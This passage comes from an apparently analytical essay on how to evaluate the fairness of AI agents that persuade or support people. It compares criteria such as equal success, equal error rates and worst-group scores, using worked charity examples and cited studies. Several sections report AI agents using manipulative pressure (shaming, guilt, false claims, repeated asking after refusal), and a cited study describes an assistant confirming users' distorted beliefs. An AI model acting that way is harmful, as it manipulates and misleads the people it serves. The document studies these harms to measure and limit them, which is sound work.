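The law treats the last two cases the same way, but only the introverts have lost something they wanted. Their best chance of a remedy may be to challenge the company's advertising. If the company advertised an app as helping anyone who felt low, while knowing that it regularly failed people who wrote short messages, the advertisement could be misleading under both EU and US law. A user with a diagnosed anxiety disorder might also have a claim under disability law, though American courts disagree about how far that law covers online-only services. Otherwise, a company may lawfully sell a support system that works much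 better for talkative people.

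## What should a fairness evaluation of an influencing agent require?

The law does not regulate most performance gaps between personas, so developers and auditors have to choose their own standard. He, Liao and colleagues compared success rates, but equal success is a poor goal for an agent that tries to influence people. If one group has less reason to say yes, the agent can equalize success only by persuading more of that group to accept something they don't want, or by persuading fewer willing people in the other group. A better evaluation would separately measure how the agent treats users who would welcome the outcome and users who would reject it. In emotional support, where almost everyone wants to feel better, the result for the worst-served group matters most.

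The right criterion therefore depends on what the agent is for. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that a general-purpose language model can't be fair across all its uses, because different populations and uses call for different standards. They recommend evaluating particular uses and their associated harms. They also point out that fairness doesn't compose, so a system can fail a fairness test even if each of its components passes. A fair strategy planner and a fair language model don't guarantee a fair agent, so the evaluation has to cover whole conversations.

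### Six criteria

Let $S=1$ if a conversation succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let $E=1$ if the user would endorse the outcome on reflection, knowing who was speaking, what the agent was trying to achieve and what it left out, and let $E=0$ if the user would reject it. The agent can make two errors in group $g$. It can persuade someone who would reject the outcome, at a rate $W_g$, or fail someone who would welcome it, at a rate $F_g$:

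$$W_g = P(S=1 \mid E=0, g), \qquad F_g = P(S=0 \mid E=1, g).$$

| Criterion | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Equal success | The agent succeeds equally often with both groups | $P(S=1 \mid A) = P(S=1 \mid B)$ |
| Equal added effect | The agent raises both groups' rates by the same amount over the rate without it, $\mathrm{SR}^0_g$ | $\mathrm{SR}_A - \mathrm{SR}^0_A = \mathrm{SR}_B - \mathrm{SR}^0_B$ |
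| Best score for the worst-off group | Of the available agents $\pi$, choose the one with the highest benefit $U_g$ for the group it serves worst | $\max_{\pi} \min_{g} U_g(\pi)$ |
| Same reply to the same message | The user's group makes no difference to the reply to any message $x$ | $P(\text{reply} \mid x, A) = P(\text{reply} \mid x, B)$ |
| Equal use of pressure tactics | Both groups are equally likely to face a tactic such as shaming ($T=1$) | $P(T=1 \mid A) = P(T=1 \mid B)$ |
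| Equal error rates | Both errors are equally common in both groups | $W_A = W_B$ and $F_A = F_B$ |

### When equal success means more wrongful persuasion

Suppose a charity agent talks to 100 users in each of two groups. On reflection, 70 users in group A and 40 in group B would endorse donating. In both groups, the agent persuades 80 per cent of these users and 10 per cent of the rest.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B, raised to equal success |
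|---|---|---|---|
| Would endorse donating | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Endorsers persuaded | 56 | 32 | 32 |
| Others persuaded | 3 | 6 | 27 |
| Total successes | 59 | 38 | 59 |
| Share of the others persuaded | 10% | 10% | 45% |

The error rates are equal, yet the success rates differ by 21 points, slightly more than the average charity gap that He, Liao and colleagues reported. To reach 59 successes in group B without persuading more endorsers, the agent would have to persuade 27 of the 60 people who would reject donating, instead of six. Even if it persuaded every endorser in the group, it would still need 19 of those 60.

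The arithmetic is general. If a share $e_g$ of each group would endorse the outcome and the error rates are equal, the gap is

$$\mathrm{SR}_A - \mathrm{SR}_B = (e_A - e_B)(1 - F - W) = 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21.$$

The gap disappears only if the groups have the same share of endorsers, or if $1-F = W$, meaning the agent persuades people equally often whether or not they would endorse the outcome. An agent that made no errors would have a wider gap, with 70 successes in group A and 40 in group B.

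This is a simple case of a wider conflict between fairness criteria. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied scores such as the estimated chance that a defendant will be arrested again. Their first condition is that the scores are calibrated in each group, so that about 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 are arrested again. The other two are that the people who are arrested again have the same average score in both groups, and that the people who aren't do too. They proved that no method can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, meaning the same share of people who are arrested again. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

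For a persuasive agent, the counterpart of calibration is that a "yes" should be equally reliable in both groups. In the example, it is less reliable in group B, where six of the 38 donors (16 per cent) would reject the donation on reflection, compared with three of 59 (5 per cent) in group A. Group B's share would fall to 5 per cent only if the agent wrongly persuaded fewer than two of that group's 60 unwilling users, or about 3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in group A. The groups must therefore differ either in their error rates or in how reliable a yes is.

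Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend which condition to give up. For persuasion, there is a good case for keeping the error rates equal across groups, because an unwilling user's complaint is about how likely the agent was to persuade them, and that doesn't depend on how many other people in their group were willing. A charity deciding how many donors to offer refunds would care more about what share of the donors who said yes were willing.

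### What counts as an equal effect

Comparing added effects avoids crediting the agent with donations that people would have made anyway. But "the same effect" can mean several things. Suppose 50 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B would donate without the agent, and 70 and 30 per cent would donate with it. The added effect is 20 percentage points in both groups.

Economists often use the persuasion rate instead. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) defines it as the share of people who act after hearing a message, among those who wouldn't have acted without it:

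$$\theta_g = \frac{\mathrm{SR}_g - \mathrm{SR}^0_g}{1 - \mathrm{SR}^0_g}.$$

By this measure, the agent persuaded 40 per cent of the available people in group A and 22 per cent in group B. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) also describes a backward rate, which measures what share of the people who acted did so because of the message. This rate is 29 per cent in group A and 67 per cent in group B, so group B now has the higher rate. The backward rate suits questions of responsibility, such as how many of a group's donations the agent caused.

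Both rates assume that the message never puts anyone off. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) mentions distrust, annoyance and a feeling of coercion as reasons it might. If it does, a 20-point rise in group A could mean that the agent persuaded 20 per cent of the group and put nobody off, or that it persuaded 50 per cent and put off 30 per cent who would otherwise have given. In group B, the share persuaded must be between 20 and 30 per cent.

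Even a large randomised experiment can't settle which is true, because it can't show how the same person would act both with and without talking to the agent. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, prove this for programmes such as job training. They show that researchers can calculate error rates by group if they assume the programme never harms anyone, but can otherwise calculate only a range. That assumption is reasonable for job training but risky for an agent that keeps asking for money.

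Equal added effects may also be undesirable. In Mrkva and colleagues' research on nudges, good defaults helped people of lower socioeconomic status most, and an evaluation that required equal effects would have penalized this result. *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods* (2023) similarly argues against forcing estimated effects to be equal, because policymakers often need to know how effects differ between groups. It makes an exception for models that decide who gets what, which would include a planner that chooses its tactics by their predicted effect on each user.

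### The worst-off group and levelling down

Looking only at gaps can favour an agent that is worse for every group. In the support test by He, Liao and colleagues, ProCoT had a narrower gap between open and conservative users than PPDPP (26 points against 36), but both groups did better with PPDPP. Comparing the agents by how well their worst-off group did correctly ranks PPDPP higher.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call it "levelling down" when a developer makes the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. In the charity example, an agent could reach equal success by persuading only 35 of group A's 70 endorsers instead of 56. Twenty-one people who would have been glad to give would not do so, and group B would gain nothing. Levelling down does more damage in medicine, where lowering a cancer test's detection rate for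 men to match the rate for women means missing more cancers. They also describe how the city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them, a decision the Supreme Court upheld in 1971. The closure denied the pools to everyone equally but still expressed contempt for Black residents.

They allow some exceptions. Taking an unjustified advantage away from one group may be the only way to share a scarce good, and a temporary loss can put pressure on an institution to change. When opponents sued to stop Benton County, Oregon, from marrying same-sex couples, the county suspended all marriage licences until the courts had ruled. A developer who held back a support system until it worked for introverts would similarly deprive extraverts of a useful service in the meantime.

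Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach a set level, instead of equal rates. They tested this on census data with a classifier that gave women far fewer positive decisions than men. Enforcing equality in the standard way raised the women's rate and lowered the men's. A minimum rate raised the women's rate to match the men's without lowering the men's, but it reduced overall accuracy.

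That solution works when a positive decision is good for the person. For persuasion, it would repeat the original mistake, because a minimum success rate of 59 per cent would again require wrongly persuading 45 per cent of group B's unwilling users. The minimum should apply to something users want, such as the share of willing users whom the agent serves ($1-F_g$) or the average reduction in their distress.

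Worst-group scores also need large samples. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 60 per cent with each of eight groups, and a test includes 40 conversations per group. The lowest of the eight measured rates will average about 49 per cent by chance alone. An agent tested on more groups will therefore tend to look worse even if it performs equally well with all of them. Another reason to prefer a minimum level is that the worst-group criterion can justify large losses for everyone else for a tiny gain to the worst-off group.

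### Same reply, fair reply?

A counterfactual audit can show that an agent treats users differently based on the identity they state, but not whether it should. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. Half of the 16,000 questions in their own benchmark call for a distinction between groups. One asks which headgear a shop with a no-hats rule might refuse to allow at a job interview, a baseball cap or a hijab. The right answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice.

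They score models on how often they recognise relevant differences, and separately on whether they avoid unwarranted distinctions. Across ten models, they found that existing bias-reduction methods could make models worse at recognising relevant differences. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that such failures may occur because treating everyone alike is easier than working out whether a difference matters, rather than because models lack the ability.

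An evaluator could borrow this two-part design for a supportive agent. Some messages would make identity irrelevant, such as a question about sleep, and others would make it matter, such as a request for a support group where the user will feel at home. An agent that gave the same replies whatever the user's identity would pass on the sleep question but fail on the support group request.

Language models also vary their replies to identical messages, so an evaluator needs to know how much variation is normal. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) compares the claims in long replies and tests whether replies to different groups differ more than replies within one group do.

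### Equal pressure can still be too much pressure

Researchers can count an agent's tactics directly from its messages. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, had three language models write messages about climate and energy policy for men, women and four age groups, and scored each message with a Persuasion Bias Index:

$$\mathrm{PBI} = \frac{H-L}{H+L} + \frac{C-D}{C+D} + 0.1\,n.$$

Here $H$ and $L$ count verbs that suggest high and low agency, $C$ counts expressions of certainty such as "must", $D$ counts hedges such as "might", and $n$ counts imperatives. A message with three high-agency verbs, one low-agency verb, four expressions of certainty, one hedge and three imperatives scores $0.5 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.4$. When the prompts included a theme and a region, messages for men had higher scores than messages for women.

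The index measures assertiveness, which isn't the same as pressure. For example, "Check our accounts before you decide" is a command that applies no pressure, while "I had hoped you might care about these children" uses guilt despite its hedged wording. An evaluator of an influencing agent would need to look for specific tactics, such as shaming, false claims and asking again after a refusal.

Removing one measured difference can also widen another. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (Islam, 2026), a language model rewrote pairs of these messages to make them more alike. Shrinking the gap in the index increased the average difference in assertiveness, certainty, directness and warmth, as judged by two separate families of models. The paper also warns against using the same judge to choose the rewrites and to evaluate them, since this guarantees some improvement. The same problem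 affects any planner trained on a critic's scores and then tested with that critic.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it changed people's beliefs or behaviour, so the paper measures the harm of the process separately from the harm of the outcome. Groups could therefore differ in how much pressure they face without differing in how often they give in, or vice versa.

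The biggest problem with requiring equal pressure is that an agent can comply by shaming everyone. An evaluation should set a limit on tactics that nobody should face, rather than require that all groups face them equally. For milder tactics, the evaluator should compare how the agent responds to a refusal, rather than how much it pushes over the whole conversation. A group that refuses more often could face more pressure in total even if the agent responds to every refusal in the same way.

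### Finding out what users endorse on reflection

Equal error rates are the most informative of the six criteria for persuasion, but calculating them requires knowing what each user would endorse. One practical way to find out is to tell participants afterwards what the agent was trying to do, then let them privately change their decision, whether it was yes or no. In group A of the charity example, 30 people would finally decline, including three who had first said yes, so $W_A$ would be 10 per cent.

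The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues partly did this by letting readers reconsider their choice between a book and \$1. Only 30 to 39 per cent of readers had kept the book at first, so the five-point fall after the reveal amounted to about one in seven of them. But the share also fell by 3.2 points among readers whose chatbot placed sponsored books first and described every book neutrally, and by 5.0 points among readers who had known all along that the chatbot was promoting certain books. Some people may therefore have been reacting to how the researchers explained the experiment rather than to anything the chatbot had said.

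People can also fail to regret things they should. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an AI assistant, found that some people sent messages the AI had drafted for them and later said things like "it wasn't me". Others acted on distorted beliefs that the AI had confirmed, for instance by ending relationships or moving house. Most of this second group still held those beliefs, so an evaluation that counted only regret would have recorded them as satisfied.

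Outcomes such as debt, savings or well-being, measured some weeks later, are therefore a useful check. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of a well-being app with a chatbot, aimed at US college students. The researchers needed a control group to tell whether the app improved well-being or only protected students against a decline. If students normally feel worse as the term goes on, those whose well-being stays level have benefited.

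### Which criteria suit which agent

For emotional support, every group should reach a minimum level of improvement compared with having no agent or with the service the agent replaces. After that, the developer should prioritize the group that benefits least. Few people would, on reflection, object to feeling better, so wrongful persuasion is rare and the main error is failing someone who wanted help. A two-part audit of stated identities can usefully supplement this evaluation. Once every group is above the minimum, a remaining gap is a reason to keep improving the agent, but not to withhold it from those it helps most.

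When an agent persuades people for their own good, for example to pay off an expensive debt, it matters both when it fails to persuade someone the advice would help and when it persuades someone the advice would harm. Advice that is good for most people can be bad for some, such as a low-paid worker who needs their pension contribution for rent. Equal error rates fit this case best. Equal added effects are less suitable because people who know less about money may have more to gain. The good purpose doesn't excuse manipulation, so the ceiling on pressure still applies.

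Someone may also have to decide whom such an agent contacts in the first place. *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) proposes that among people whom a decision would affect in the same way, group membership should make no difference to the decision. With $D$ as the decision and $R$ as the pair of outcomes a person would have with and without the contact, the condition is

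$$P(D \mid R, g) = P(D \mid R).$$

*Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023) uses a similar condition based on how much each person would benefit, but adds that one should first find out why the benefit differs between groups. If introverts gain little from a support agent because it never asks follow-up questions, contacting fewer introverts would satisfy the condition but leave them worse off.

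For persuasion that serves someone else, such as fundraising or sales, equal error rates across groups matter less than a low limit on the rate of wrongful persuasion in every group. If an agent talked 45 per cent of unwilling users in both groups into donating, its error rates would be equal, but it would still wrong those users. Failing to persuade a willing donor is a smaller loss, because they can donate without the agent's help, provided it gave them as much information as everyone else. The limit should be lower where a mistake does more harm. For example, an unwanted \$10 donation hurts a poor user more than a rich one.

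In bargaining, the evaluation also has to compare prices. If a haggler pays \$250 for the camera and an agreeable customer pays \$285, success rates don't reveal the difference. A shop with equal numbers of each could charge everyone \$267.50 and take in the same amount. The haggler would lose \$17.50, but the agreeable customer would gain the same amount, so this wouldn't be the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise.

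### What a report should contain

These items would let a reader check most claims about the fairness of an influencing agent:

- **Signed gaps with intervals.** The report should give the direction of each gap, because absolute gaps hide who is behind and, as the chance calculation for the income gap showed, look large even when nothing is there. Islam's index for age has this problem, since it uses the variance between the four age groups.
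- **Numbers of conversations and profiles.** A thousand conversations with eight simulated characters are still a test of eight characters. The report should also count people who left early, or a group that gives up on the agent will disappear from the results.
- **Combined attributes.** Rates for one attribute at a time can hide a group that does much worse, such as the introverted, conservative and neurotic character with whom PPDPP usually failed. Three two-way attributes make eight combinations. At about 380 conversations each, enough to detect a ten-point gap between two of them, the test needs about 3,000 conversations.
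- **A baseline without the agent.** It helps to have a neutral agent as well. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 26.8 per cent of readers chose a sponsored book with the neutral chatbot, only slightly more than from the search page, so nearly all of the persuasive chatbot's effect came from the instruction to persuade. The control group in the study by Akbulut and colleagues read cards that favoured the same side as the model. That comparison shows what the conversation adds to one-sided information, which may be less than its full effect.
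- **Tactics by group.** These should include what the agent says about the alternatives. Salvi and colleagues found that sponsored books sold best when the chatbot added warnings about other books or described them flatly. A count of pushy remarks about the sponsored book would have missed this.
- **Later regret or well-being.** The report should say when and how the evaluators asked, and what users knew by then.
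- **A check with real people.** They should come from the population that will use the agent, because Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between countries.

The last item is still necessary when real and simulated users give similar average scores. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasion tailored to personas, had the same persuader talk to people and to simulated clients. The average scores for effect were 4.94 with people and 4.77 with simulated clients, but the correlations between the two sets of scores were only 0.4 to 0.5, so scores from simulation account for about 16 to 25 per cent of the variation in scores with people. The paper takes these results as support for using simulated clients as a cheaper substitute. They may be good enough for ranking agents overall, but a simulation could have the right average and still be wrong about which users are easily persuaded.

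A fairness evaluation should report how well an agent does in each group, not just that it does well in most of them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that the model's advantage over human persuaders held in 45 of 49 subgroups. This count shows that the advantage was widespread, but not how much it varied, because a 2-point advantage and a 25-point advantage would count the same.

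### The data needed to find a gap can also be used to exploit it

To test whether an agent takes advantage of anxious or poor users, an evaluator has to know which users are anxious or poor, and the same information would help a company target them. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) asked people for their age, gender, politics and religiosity, sorted them into 24 groups and showed them charity appeals written for particular groups. In one of two experiments, appeals that fitted the reader did better than generic ones. In the other, appeals written for the wrong kind of reader did worse. A fairness audit would collect much the same four facts. The experiments tested only very small donations, since participants were dividing ten cents.

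If a company refuses to collect users' demographic data, its agent might still treat groups differently, and nobody would have the data to check. Anthis and colleagues point out that language models can readily infer a writer's age, location and gender from ordinary text, even when these attributes are withheld.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the audit separate from the service. An outside auditor could recruit paid volunteers, measure their traits by questionnaire and have them talk to the agent, which would never see their answers. The company would receive only group results. Volunteers may not respond as ordinary users do, and results for a small combined group could still identify someone. A dishonest seller could also exploit a finding that neurotic customers are the easiest to sell to, even without names. For sales agents, it may therefore be better to publish whether each group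 is below the ceiling and give the details only to a regulator.

Some of the most important checks need no sensitive data. An auditor can read transcripts to find false claims and repeated requests after a refusal without knowing who the user was. If a support agent records distress before and after each conversation, the auditor can also examine the tenth of users who improved least. Some of these users will have improved little by chance, and the auditor can't tell whether most of them are introverts without personality data. But their conversations may show what went wrong, such as the agent failing to follow up on a short first message.
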